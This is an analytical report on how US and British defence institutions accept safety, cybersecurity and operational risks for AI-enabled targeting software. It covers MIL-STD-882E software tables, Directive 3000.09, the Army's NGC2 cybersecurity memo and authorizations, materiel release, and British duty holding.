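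Neither the Air Force notice nor the section of the U.S. Code that defines the new post mentions safety risk. The natural reading is that a portfolio acquisition executive now signs for serious risks, while high risks still go to the component acquisition executive. An Air Force portfolio executive could then approve a program's next stage and still have to wait for the component acquisition executive to accept a high risk in that program.

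The portfolio executive, who signs for serious risks, has more power than before. Under the statute, program managers normally report directly to the executive, who also controls dedicated engineers and developmental testers. An executive who can move money between programs can pay for a repair instead of accepting the risk. But the executive is also under pressure to deliver quickly and now has authority over people who produce the safety evidence, so the user representative's concurrence is a more important check than it used to be.

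### Why software has its own tables

According to the standard, estimating the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best". A program instead assesses how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has over it.

Each software function gets a category from 1 to 5 based on its degree of control. The category and the severity together determine a software criticality index, which sets the level of rigor, meaning how deeply the program must analyze and test that function. The program must do this work before anyone can judge the software's contribution to risk, which the index itself does not measure.

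For a mishap that could kill, the tables work out as follows:

| Control category | What the software does | Index and required work | If the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1: analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High: acquisition executive |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time to intervene, or displays information an operator must act on at once | 1: the same | High: acquisition executive |
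| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2: analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious: portfolio executive |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3: analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium: program manager |
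| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5: none | No risk to accept |

Index 4, which requires only safety-specific testing, applies to less severe outcomes.

### How a label can move the signature

Suppose two teams assess the same target-ranking software. Both agree that an outdated entry could get a family killed, so the severity is catastrophic.

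The first team looks at what happens after the commander approves a strike. If the launcher leaves, the screen has to show this in time, and the commander has to cancel at once. The team labels the software semi-autonomous, which gives it an index of 1. The program must analyze everything down to the code. If it skips any of this analysis, it has to record the software's contribution as a high risk. It can then either pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk, with the user representative's agreement.

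The second team reasons that the list only informs the commander, who makes the decision. The team therefore labels the software influential, which gives it an index of 3. The program no longer has to analyze the detailed design or the code. If the program also skips the remaining required work, the software's contribution is a medium risk, which the program manager can accept without asking the user representative to concur.

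The software and the possible deaths are the same in both cases. The lead systems engineer, who is responsible for applying the standard, works for the program manager, so the manager's staff can choose the label that returns the decision to the manager. They could do this in good faith, because "it only gives advice" sounds like a fair description of decision support.

Under the ordinary matrix, a program manager can accept a potentially fatal hazard only if it is improbable, generally defined in the standard as a probability of less than one in a million. But under the software route, the manager can accept a medium contribution to risk without any estimate of probability.

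The risk levels in the last column apply only when the required work is missing or undefined. When a program finishes the work, the results go into the normal risk assessment. The levels describe the software's contribution to a hazard, so the hazard as a whole still needs its own score, which may be higher.

For that assessment, the optional appendix on software gives example criteria based on how many barriers remain after a software defect occurs. The risk is high if the defect could lead directly to a death or no independent interlock would prevent one, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain. These criteria don't depend on how the team labeled the software, so the label has its greatest effect on programs that skip required work. For example, a defect in the ranking software that leaves only the commander's judgment between a bad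 entry and the farmhouse would be serious, and it would go to the portfolio executive even if the team had labeled the software influential.

### Whether "influential" is the right label

The standard's definitions support the second team less than it might expect. Influential software provides "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible outcomes. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical". But the criticality matrix has an entry for influential software with a catastrophic outcome, which a strict reading of the definitions would rule out. This looks like a drafting error, and it lets a program office argue for either reading.

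Category 3 expressly includes software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, but it requires several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. A headquarters might qualify if it had two unconnected sources for the launcher's position and a separate alarm for lost data, but it would not qualify if it read everything from a single list.

Category 2 isn't a perfect fit either, because the need for immediate action begins only after the commander gives approval. Until then, doing nothing is safe because no shell is on its way. In the earlier example, the entry disappeared from the commander's screen seven minutes before the battery was due to fire. During those minutes, the display showed information that someone had to act on at once.

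The categories apply to functions, so a careful team would score these two separately. It would put the function that reports changes after approval in category 2. The ranking function would go in category 3 if the team could show independent safeguards, and in category 2 otherwise. This costs more, but it is the safer reading when the only evidence of human control is that a human is present.

The required work is also poorly suited to learned software. Code analysis can reveal that an ordinary program calculates an entry's age using the wrong clock, but it can't explain why a neural network mistakes a tractor for a launcher, because the network's code shows only how it multiplies numbers. A team could complete every task for index 1 and learn less about the detector than it would from a good independent test set.

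Command networks also combine software from several programs. One office may own the fusion software, another the ranking software and a third the battery's fire-control computer, and each can truthfully describe its own part as supplying information to the next. Under the standard, programs are supposed to reassess the control categories of older software when they connect it to a larger system, but according to its software appendix, ownership of the overall system can be hard to determine. Without an owner for the whole chain, no office is well placed to sign for a hazard that arises from how its parts interact.

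### Probabilities nobody can measure

Trials with staffs can rarely establish the probability that the matrix requires. Suppose a program treats each strike decision as one exposure and assumes, pessimistically, that every wrong approval kills someone. With the 95 percent bound from the previous section, the rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 9.5 percent after 30 clean trials, so the hazard could be "probable" and its risk therefore high. After 300 clean trials the hazard could still be "occasional", which is also high risk. About 3,000 would lower the risk to serious. Lowering it to medium would take some 3 million clean trials, or 114 years of nonstop testing for one staff at 20 minutes per trial.

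The pessimistic assumption matters because the chance of a death per decision falls by a factor of ten if people are near only one abandoned position in ten. But testers cannot learn from a trial how often families would return to their farms in a future war.

Changing the unit of exposure can also change who must sign for the risk. Suppose one strike in 10,000 kills someone by mistake. Measured per strike, that probability counts as remote, so the risk is serious. A force that makes 2,000 such strikes a year should expect 0.2 of these deaths a year. Measured per year, that counts as frequent, so the risk is high. Under Arnold's rule, a hazard probability is "without meaning" unless the team attaches it to a period of exposure. The DoD standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, but it does not specify which unit a command-and-control program should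 use.

### Harm that passes through a human

In the software appendix, a human action counts as much as an interlock. That gives human checks too much credit in decision support. Suppose an analyst, a commander and an officer at the battery each miss an outdated entry 1 time in 10. If their errors are unrelated, only 1 outdated entry in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three read the same frozen screen, and it shows the entry as three minutes old, none of them has a reason to object. The program might count three human actions and call the risk low, although it has closer to one independent check.

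Arnold's engineers use a stricter rule, which assumes a human error rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 in safety-critical work. If a team there relies on a human action as a major mitigation, it cannot rate the mishap's probability below "occasional", however good the training. The DoD matrix rates a catastrophic hazard with "occasional" probability as high risk. A command-and-control program that adopted this rule would therefore have to send any potentially fatal hazard that depends mainly on a human check to the acquisition executive. Under the "influential" label, the software's part in the same hazard could go to the program manager instead.

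Arnold tests hardware in fixed facilities, so its error rates may not apply to a command post. If they don't, they are probably too low, since an officer deciding under fire has less time than a technician with a checklist. The program's own figures for how often staffs catch planted errors would be the best replacement.

### A matrix informed by STPA

One proposed response is to base part of the matrix on STPA. The team keeps the severity scale, but it judges how well the design controls each scenario that could cause a mishap instead of guessing how often the mishap will happen.

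A simple version could use the standard's order of preference. The team would rate control as weak if the only protection against the frozen screen were a rule that officers should telephone for confirmation. Control would be moderate if the screen calculated ages from its own clock and showed a warning. It would be strong if the permission to fire also expired after 10 minutes without a fresh sighting, and testers had confirmed that it did. The whole hazard would take the rating of its worst-controlled scenario, so weak control of frozen screens would make the overall rating weak even if control of faulty radar clocks were strong.

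This is useful for decision support because the team can inspect and test a control, while a figure such as "one in a million" for an officer's error of judgment is usually a guess. The rating also shows what needs fixing and helps the team avoid overlooking hazards that nobody can quantify.

But the STPA rating still requires judgment. Two teams may disagree about whether a warning is a moderate or a weak control, and a strong control may be a poor use of money if the scenario it guards against almost never occurs. The officials who sign also need to compare a software hazard with a faulty brake, and even a rough frequency lets them do that. It would make sense to use the STPA rating to find and rank the weak spots, then add measured rates where trials can provide them.

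A program could try this without waiting for a new edition of the standard if its service formally approves the tailored matrix and derives it from the DoD tables. Arnold already asks its analysts to consider STPA for software and control systems. Its rule also forbids them to leave out a hazard just because they cannot quantify it.

### Whether a mistaken strike is a mishap

This scoring applies only if the shell on the farmhouse counts as a mishap. It does under the standard, which defines a mishap by unintentional death, injury or damage, because nobody meant to kill the family. The department's accident-reporting definition, quoted in an Air Force glossary, supports the same conclusion, since it covers unplanned events and includes injuries that DoD activities cause to people outside the department.

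A program office could object that the commander planned the strike and the gun worked correctly, so errors in choosing targets are a matter for commanders and the law of war, not for safety engineers. The standard's wording partly supports this objection, because it extends "mishap" to environmental damage from planned events but not to harm to people from such events.

The objection is stronger for some deaths than for others. If the launcher is at the farm and the commander has estimated two civilian deaths and judged them lawful, those deaths are an expected result of the plan, and it would be a stretch to call them a mishap. If the launcher has gone and the software presented an old position as current, the strike itself is a mistake, and a design fault contributed to it. The standard's foreword also states the aim of building risk management into engineering instead of leaving hazards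 as operational considerations. On balance, the mistaken strike belongs in the hazard log.

Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that programs must identify, but it did not settle the question. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap. The action plan behind the amendment called for features such as making a weapon safe, aborting it after launch or adjusting its yield, which all apply to munitions.

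*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) lists AI-enabled targeting tools among the ways engineers can help reduce civilian harm. Better tools may well do that, but a program that treats its target list only as a safeguard is less likely to log it as a hazard.

If a mistaken strike counts as a mishap, it is scored as catastrophic and an official has to accept the remaining risk. If it is treated only as a matter for requirements, the contractor has to meet the specification, but nobody has to sign for the risk that remains.

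### Senior review of autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 adds a separate and much more senior review for some weapons. DoD first issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. According to DeLuca and Vega, its general policy is that commanders and operators must be able to maintain judgment over the use of force, and that the weapons must go through rigorous verification and testing.

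Under the 2023 edition, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman must approve it before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

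The directive's exemptions from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain human-supervised defenses against incoming attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The term "semi-autonomous" can cause confusion because MIL-STD-882E requires its most demanding level of analysis for "semi-autonomous" software that could kill.

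Decision support normally falls outside the review, because the software recommends a target and a human selects it. Software that ranks launchers for a commander's approval is not an autonomous weapon, even if the ranking uses AI and the commander nearly always agrees with it.

A change in how approval works could make the system an autonomous weapon under the directive. Suppose developers connect the list directly to the battery and let it fire after 60 seconds unless the commander objects. The directive would then class the system as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because it can select and engage a target without further human input, and as supervised, because the commander can override it. The system could also become autonomous if the commander approves a strike on one launcher but the munition can choose a different vehicle when it arrives.

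Whether a system needs the senior review depends on who selects the target, however little thought goes into the selection. An officer who approves thousands of recommendations a day, with only seconds for each, is still selecting targets. The system making those recommendations would stay outside the review, and the hazard log would be the main place where an acquisition official has to accept the risk that the officer approves a bad recommendation.

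## Accepting cybersecurity risk: the US Army's new command system

Software that produces target lists cannot run on a military network until an authorizing official accepts its cybersecurity risk and grants an authority to operate, even if the right officials have already accepted all its safety risks. The public rarely sees these decisions, but in 2025 reporters obtained a memo in which the authorizing official for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) called the prototype "very high risk".

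### From category to decision

Federal agencies make this decision through the Risk Management Framework. The program first categorizes the system by how much harm would result if someone read its data without permission, altered the data, or cut users off from it. All three would matter for the target list in the farm-track example. An enemy who read the list would know which launchers to move. Changing a time stamp could misdirect a shell to an abandoned position, and shutting down the server would leave the staff with only telephones and paper maps.

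The category determines a starting set of controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, limits on who can open a file, and logs of what each user does. The program adapts these controls to the system, installs them, and has assessors check them. An assessor might log in as a supply clerk, try to open the target list, then look for a record of the attempt.

If the clerk gets in, the program adds the failed control to a list of unresolved weaknesses, with a plan and a date for fixing it. The length of this list is a poor guide to the danger, because a system that fails 20 of its 300 controls may be missing 20 training certificates, or it may be missing 19 and have no access control on its target list. Assessors therefore also judge how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness and how much damage would follow.

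The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system, and can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Conditions might limit the software to one training range for six months. According to a guide for vendors from CTTSO, a US government office that develops counterterrorism technology, a refusal can keep a product out of operation until its weaknesses are fixed, which may delay or end the project.

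### What the signature leaves out

By signing, the official accepts the risk that an intruder, a careless user or a security flaw will expose, corrupt or block the system's data, and the damage this would do to the mission and to other systems on the network. The official does not judge whether the AI gives good advice. Even if the software satisfies every security control, including those for encryption, access and logging, its detector can still mistake a tractor for a launcher, which could lead a battery to shell it.

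The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* says the goal of AI in command software is to enable "human decisions at machine speed". Trials with staffs are needed to show whether those decisions are sound. A commander who hears only that the software is "authorized" could easily assume that somebody has already checked this.

Security and the quality of advice overlap when an attacker causes the bad advice, for instance by feeding a planning assistant a forged report. The authorizing official has to consider how the forged report could get in, while operational testers are better placed to find out how often a staff would believe it.

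### Seven weeks from award to memo

On July 18, 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million agreement with a team led by Anduril, a defense technology company. The team had 11 months to deliver a prototype to the 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Although the Army used an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract that GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes as outside the government's general contracting rules, the system still needed cybersecurity approval.

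NGC2 has four layers. When a drone spots the launcher, radios and satellites in the transport layer carry its report to servers and tablets in the infrastructure layer. The data layer puts the report into a form that every program can use, and applications display it or turn it into a fire mission. The Army's older systems handled artillery, supply and airspace separately, which slowed staffs down but meant that someone who broke into one system did not automatically get the data in the others. Limits on each user's access matter much more when everything shares a data layer.

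The memo came on September 5 from Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorizing official, so the warning came from the person whose approval the system needed. Chiulli reported to the chief information officer, not the program manager.

Stone (2025), in the Reuters article *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, reported findings that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and that no log tracked what they did. On such a system, a supply clerk could read the target list, and so could an enemy who picked up the clerk's unlocked tablet. If someone misused the list, investigators would have no record to work from.

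The platform also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity weaknesses in its code, and three more each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. Automated scans often flag code that no attacker could reach, so some of the weaknesses in those three applications may be harmless, but nobody can tell how many without reviewing them. Chiulli wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

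The "very high risk" rating reflected how likely an adversary was to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. It is a cybersecurity rating, separate from the four safety levels in MIL-STD-882E.

Breaking Defense first reported the memo. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". Chiulli was criticizing how the Army was running the project, so patching the applications would not be enough to fix the problem.

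### Replies and repairs

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already addressed the concerns as a normal part of development. Palantir, one of Anduril's partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement is compatible with the memo's findings on code, which concerned third-party applications, but the statement doesn't explain who should have provided the missing access limits and logs.

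Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. By October 3 he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. He said the Army had worked with the developer to sort the weaknesses by urgency and reduce them (Collins, 2025).

Quick repairs are plausible for faults in code, which a programmer can sometimes patch in an afternoon. Deciding which of several thousand users may see which data takes longer, because each unit has to define its roles and people change roles in a fight. Access was still a prominent subject later that month. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army staff's head of networks, described the security of the Army's data environment as critical to deploying NGC2, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

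The replies that Garciga and the companies gave Reuters include no test results for the new access limits or logs. The replies may well be accurate, but they come from people with a strong interest in closing the matter.

The exercises went ahead despite the memo. The 4th Infantry Division held Ivy Sting 1 in September and Ivy Sting 2 in November, according to The Washington Times (2025). No published account reports that Chiulli refused or withdrew permission to operate, and the conditions for holding the exercises do not appear to be public. The memo's visible effect was to get weaknesses fixed while the prototype was still in use.

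There is a reasonable case for carrying on, because a prototype on a training range in Colorado puts far less at stake than the same software in a war, and soldiers find faults that assessors miss. It is also much better to discover the problems seven weeks after the award than after fielding. But the memo warned that users could misuse classified information, which is as sensitive in an exercise as anywhere else. An intruder who gained undetected access during an exercise might also still have it when the division deployed.

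### From exercises to "ready to scale"

A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, built a rival data layer for the 25th Infantry Division. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* presents this as a way to compare software options. The two divisions then tried their versions in a series of exercises.

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division tested its version of the system at division scale under simulated cyber and electronic attacks, with more than 160 computers in the field, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The same month, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, weapons and airspace data across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines.

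On June 22 the Army settled on a common data layer. Anduril leads the work, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Lockheed Martin remained responsible for putting the system into use at the 25th Infantry Division. A single data layer gives security assessors one design to examine instead of two, but any flaw they miss will reach every unit that adopts the layer. The Army made this choice a month before the July experiment that it had called the culminating event for validating NGC2.

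That experiment, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took about 10,000 soldiers to the Mojave Desert for 10 days. Soldiers told a reporter who spent four days there that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over antennas to keep them working. They also found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful.

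The Army announced on July 29, the day the experiment ended, that NGC2 was "ready to scale". Testers were very unlikely to have finished analyzing the data by then. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, was more careful and called the system "functional but not optimized". U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that NGC2 shortened the process from finding a target to striking it, but gives no times, error rates or comparison with the old system.

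In the same announcement, Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, spoke of the need to act with "speed and acceptable risk". But the announcement does not say which risks remained after the experiment or who had accepted them.

"Ready to scale" also meant different things for different units. In September, III Armored Corps began receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to get all four layers, starting with software in October. On September 30, the Army signed a contract with Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to move from experiments to fielding. The commander of I Corps said in October that equipping the whole formation by the end of fiscal year 2027 would depend on resources, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2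 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026).

### What the Army's testers have said

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, the service's operational test agency, followed these exercises closely. One of its officers, Christopher Nelson, told a conference that the command had never evaluated a true data layer because the Army had never had one. "Evaluating AI is tough," he said, according to AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. He said that asking a language model how it reached an answer only confirms the biases of the user and the model, and he invited companies to suggest a better method.

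Nelson said the command used to test a finished product and write a long report, but now does "continuous evaluation" alongside soldiers and developers. It had worked with the two divisions more than 10 times. He insisted that it remained independent and that its reports were not "all sunshine and roses", noting that it answers directly to the Army's vice chief of staff. But the vice chief, according to the Army's July announcement, is General Christopher LaNeve, who was presenting NGC2 to reporters. So the testers, though independent of the program office, still work for the leaders who want the system.

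No independent test report on NGC2 appears to be public. GAO says the command wrote detailed evaluations after several events, and summarizes one of an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers saw progress in the AI applications and in sharing data with allies. They judged the communications resilient, although the exercise had not tested their limits. About five months after the memo had called the system's vulnerabilities a very high risk, the testers left a review of them to later events.

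Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that Army Cyber Command also carried out cyber defense assessments alongside the tests in the year before the July experiment and passed its findings to the developers. Those assessments do not appear to be public either. GAO's review is independent, but it deals mainly with schedule and cost and does not show whether NGC2 helps a staff choose the right target.

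### One-time and continuous authorization

A traditional authority to operate rests on an assessment of the system at one point in time. CSET reports complaints that the process is slow, duplicative and ineffective. If 40 applications on a system like NGC2 each issued one update a month, the Army would have 480 updates a year to review. At two weeks of work per review, that would keep 20 assessors busy full time. While updates awaited review, soldiers would be using old versions with known vulnerabilities.

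Under continuous authorization, the official approves the way a team builds, checks and monitors its software. Updates that pass the agreed checks can go live without a new signature. DoD's conditions include constant monitoring, the ability to respond to attacks as they happen, and a secure process for producing the software. CSET's *Outpaced* cites DoD's criteria for continuous authorization and the department's newer Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct.

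The September 2025 prototype would have been a poor candidate for continuous authority, because nobody can monitor users continuously without logs. In October 2025, Garciga told Reuters that the Army might soon grant continuous authority to the Palantir cloud service on which NGC2 relies. This would speed up updates to the service, but it would not show that other companies' applications running on it were safe.

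By July 2026 the Army was describing a process much closer to continuous checking. Officials told Axios that each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterward. Ellis argued that building the whole system and then taking it apart for security checks "would take forever". He is probably right, given that more than 60 companies contribute to the system.

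During recent testing, the monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. This is good for network security but could create a safety hazard. If that application alerted the battery when a launcher had moved, quarantining it would remove a safeguard just before the battery fired. The people who set the quarantine rules need to know which applications commanders rely on to cancel a strike.

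Security measures can also fail because soldiers find them too hard to use. An early version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. Without that change, some crews would probably have left their tablets unlocked.

The best argument for the one-time decision is that somebody has to look at the whole system and has a clear opportunity to reject it. Chiulli's most serious finding was that everyone could see everything. A code scanner could easily miss this, because a program with no access limits can still work exactly as its programmers intended. Under continuous authorization, hundreds of small updates can each pass their checks and together produce a system that nobody has examined as a whole.

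For NGC2, the sensible course is to let routine updates through continuously and require a fresh decision for large changes, such as a new data layer or a move to a different theater. The official also needs the power to suspend continuous updates when monitoring stops working, because the monitoring was the reason for allowing them.

### Accepting another organization's approval

The military services often buy the same software, and each can waste months repeating the others' assessments. Under an arrangement called reciprocity, an authorizing official accepts evidence another organization has already gathered. If the Army has tested a mapping application's encryption, the Marine Corps can use the results instead of testing it again.

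In February 2026, Palantir announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's shared networks, had extended its existing provisional authorizations of Palantir's cloud service to cover servers on customers' own sites and in the field. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* describes the benefit as a single set of approval documents that customers can reuse on hardware of their choice.

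Reusing an earlier assessment saves time and lets assessors concentrate on what is new, but the receiving official still has to decide whether the evidence applies where the system will run. An enemy is much more likely to capture a server in the back of a truck than one in a guarded data center, even if the servers and their software are identical. The earlier assessment may also have covered only the platform, while the receiving unit adds a dozen applications of its own.

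The same caution applies within the Army as NGC2 moves from the 4th Infantry Division to I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart and often have poor connections. An administrator at Fort Carson might cut off a captured tablet within seconds, but a unit in the Philippines with no satellite link might not get the order for hours, and its own servers would keep accepting the tablet until then.

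## What commanders accept when a system reaches them

Even after the target list is approved to run on a network, soldiers need the Army's approval to use it, first in a trial and later in their own headquarters. A commander must then decide whether to rely on it in a particular fight.

Suppose that in a trial, the top entry on the software's target list is a valid target in 95 of 100 runs in open country but in only 28 of 40 runs in towns. Buildings block the radar in towns, so the ranking depends on one camera, and delivery trucks rank higher. The overall score of 88 percent across all 140 runs hides the poor performance in towns.

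### The safety release before a trial

The Army Test and Evaluation Command issues a safety release before soldiers use a new system in a trial. The release describes the known hazards and sets limits and precautions. For the town defect, the release might allow the staff to use the list freely in simulated strikes but forbid live fire at the range's mock village unless an observer can see the target.

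A safety release does not mean that the software is good enough to field. For example, a list that is wrong 30 percent of the time in towns is safe to test there if nobody fires a live round.

### Materiel release

Materiel release is the Army's decision that a system is ready to be issued to units. According to Mutuel, it certifies that the system is safe for soldiers when they use it as intended in the intended environment, that it meets its performance requirements, and that the Army can supply and maintain it.

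If the program office defined the intended environment as open country, the software could pass with the town defect unrepaired. The safety certificate concerns only soldiers, so it does not cover the family in the farmhouse, although Mutuel's office wants to include civilian harm in its hazard analysis.

The Army has traditionally used three main types of release:

| Release | When the Army uses it | What it could mean for the town defect |
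|---|---|---|
| Full | The system meets all the requirements | Developers have fixed the ranking in towns, or the requirements never covered towns |
| Conditional | Something is unfinished, so the Army sets limits and a plan for fixing it | Units may not use the ranking in towns until a retrained model passes |
| Urgent | A command needs the system before the normal process can finish | The command that asked for the system gets it with a written warning about towns |

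With a conditional or urgent release, the receiving command normally has to agree to the limits before it takes delivery.

In July 2026 the Army gave portfolio acquisition executives the authority to approve materiel release for all Army programs, as McCallum (2026) describes in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*. The new policy replaces the process in Army Regulation 770-3, which the Army had not yet updated when it announced the change. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, does not mention full, conditional and urgent releases, so it is unclear whether these types will remain in their old form.

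Program offices used to start from a long checklist and argue for removing items. Now they assess how much risk they can tolerate, considering how urgently the Army needs the system, how long it will last, how many units will get it and how complex it is. They then pick the relevant requirements from a library and agree early with safety, test and logistics staff on the evidence they need. A requirement to report performance separately for towns would therefore apply only if someone chose to add it.

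The Army tried this approach in a six-month pilot of 26 programs, mainly for hardware, with a control group. Participants reported less paperwork and faster decisions, and one drone program delivered more than eight months sooner. These are useful gains, but McCallum gives no figures on faults or accidents. Six months is also too short to learn whether a program left out a requirement it needed.

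Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, had complained that accountability was "distributed across multiple organizations and functions", according to the U.S. Army's *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. The new policy responds by concentrating a lot of power in one office. The executive who probably signs for serious safety risks would both accept the town hazard and approve the release.

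### The commander's decision for one mission

Army units assess the risk of each operation separately. The staff identifies the hazards, judges how likely and how severe they are, and adds controls. A commander senior enough to accept that level of remaining risk then decides whether to go ahead.

Suppose a brigade has to clear a town overnight, and its release allows the ranking to be used there only with the commander's approval. The staff expects to act on the top 10 entries. At the trial's error rate, about 3 of them will be wrong, although with only 40 runs, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5. If the staff's ordinary checks catch half of the errors, the brigade can expect one or two bad strikes. Requiring a second source for every target might catch 9 errors in 10 and reduce the expected number to 0.3.

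Some launchers will escape while the staff waits for the second source. The commander might accept that for one night, use the ranking only in the fields outside the town, or switch it off. Any of these could be reasonable, depending on what the launchers are about to hit.

A commander can add restrictions without consulting the program office. Lifting a limit that the release imposed is more serious, because the unit would then be using the system in a way that nobody has certified. A commander who wants to do so should ask the official who set the limit. Whatever the commander decides, the next brigade will start with the same defect unless someone reports the bad entries to the program office.

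### British duty holders

The British system relies more on named people in the operating chain, called duty holders. Each is personally accountable for controlling the risk to life from a particular military activity, such as flying a type of aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) traces this arrangement to the 2009 Nimrod Review, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft over Afghanistan with all 14 people aboard.

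There are four levels of duty holder. The most senior leaders, such as the Chief of the Defence Staff, are executive duty holders. They appoint senior duty holders, who are typically the heads of the services. Below them are operating duty holders, then delivery duty holders, who are closest to the activity. Duty holders at the three lower levels receive a letter of appointment and must formally accept it. Each must also have direct access to the duty holder above, so that they can raise concerns without going through staff officers first.

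Duty holders must keep the risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) defines a risk as ALARP when the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If engineers could hide the ranking inside town boundaries for £30,000, it would be hard to call that cost grossly disproportionate to the lives at stake, so the risk would not be ALARP until they had done it. If hiding the ranking had already removed nearly all the danger, spending another £5 million on training images from city streets might be grossly disproportionate.

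A risk can be ALARP and still be high, so someone also has to decide whether the benefit justifies it. The ministry's documents use "tolerable" inconsistently. *Element 4* treats tolerating a risk as accepting it, while the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), issued on the same day, says that tolerable "does not mean 'acceptable'". It defines a tolerable risk as one that is properly controlled and that society is willing to live with for the sake of a benefit.

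The American rules put more weight than the British ones on whether an official is senior enough to accept a risk. The British test also requires the person in charge to show why a further safeguard would not be worth its cost. At least in peacetime, an official's seniority does not justify skipping an inexpensive fix.

Combat weakens this protection. If a duty holder cannot make a risk ALARP and tolerable, they refer it up the chain, as far as the Secretary of State for Defence if necessary. The activity should then stop unless ministers have already endorsed an "overwhelming" operational need for it. But the ministry allows otherwise unacceptable risks in actual or imminent combat, and according to a footnote to the duty-holding rules, a duty holder may be unable to stop an activity that is critical to an operation. This is probably unavoidable, since a battle cannot be paused to finish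 a safety case, but it leaves duty holders least able to stop the software when its errors would matter most.

Duty holders keep their responsibilities for forces they send abroad, and the operational commander also owes those forces a duty of care. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Annex C* (2023), an earlier edition of the policy's annex on deployments, classed combat risks as operational, along with risks that arise when a commander sends forces outside their defined operating limits. Using the ranking in a town despite a ban would create a risk of the second kind.

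### Whether duty holding covers a target list

The British policy applies duty holding to military activities and does not specify whether this covers decision-support software. Firing artillery is clearly such an activity, but ranking targets on a screen is harder to classify.

Unless a regulation requires duty holding, it applies only if the responsible leader concludes that the activity poses a credible and foreseeable risk to life and that ordinary safety arrangements are inadequate. A command that is satisfied with its ordinary arrangements can therefore decline to appoint a duty holder. A footnote defines "risk to life" as a case where the outcome "has a high probability of resulting in a fatality". A strict reading could exclude software that rarely contributes to a death, even if each death would be a disaster.

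The ministry's equipment agency, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), appoints duty holders under its own *S&EP Leaflet 09/2015* (2024) when operating a platform, a non-standard activity or a significant exercise poses a credible risk to life, including to members of the public. A target list alone does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

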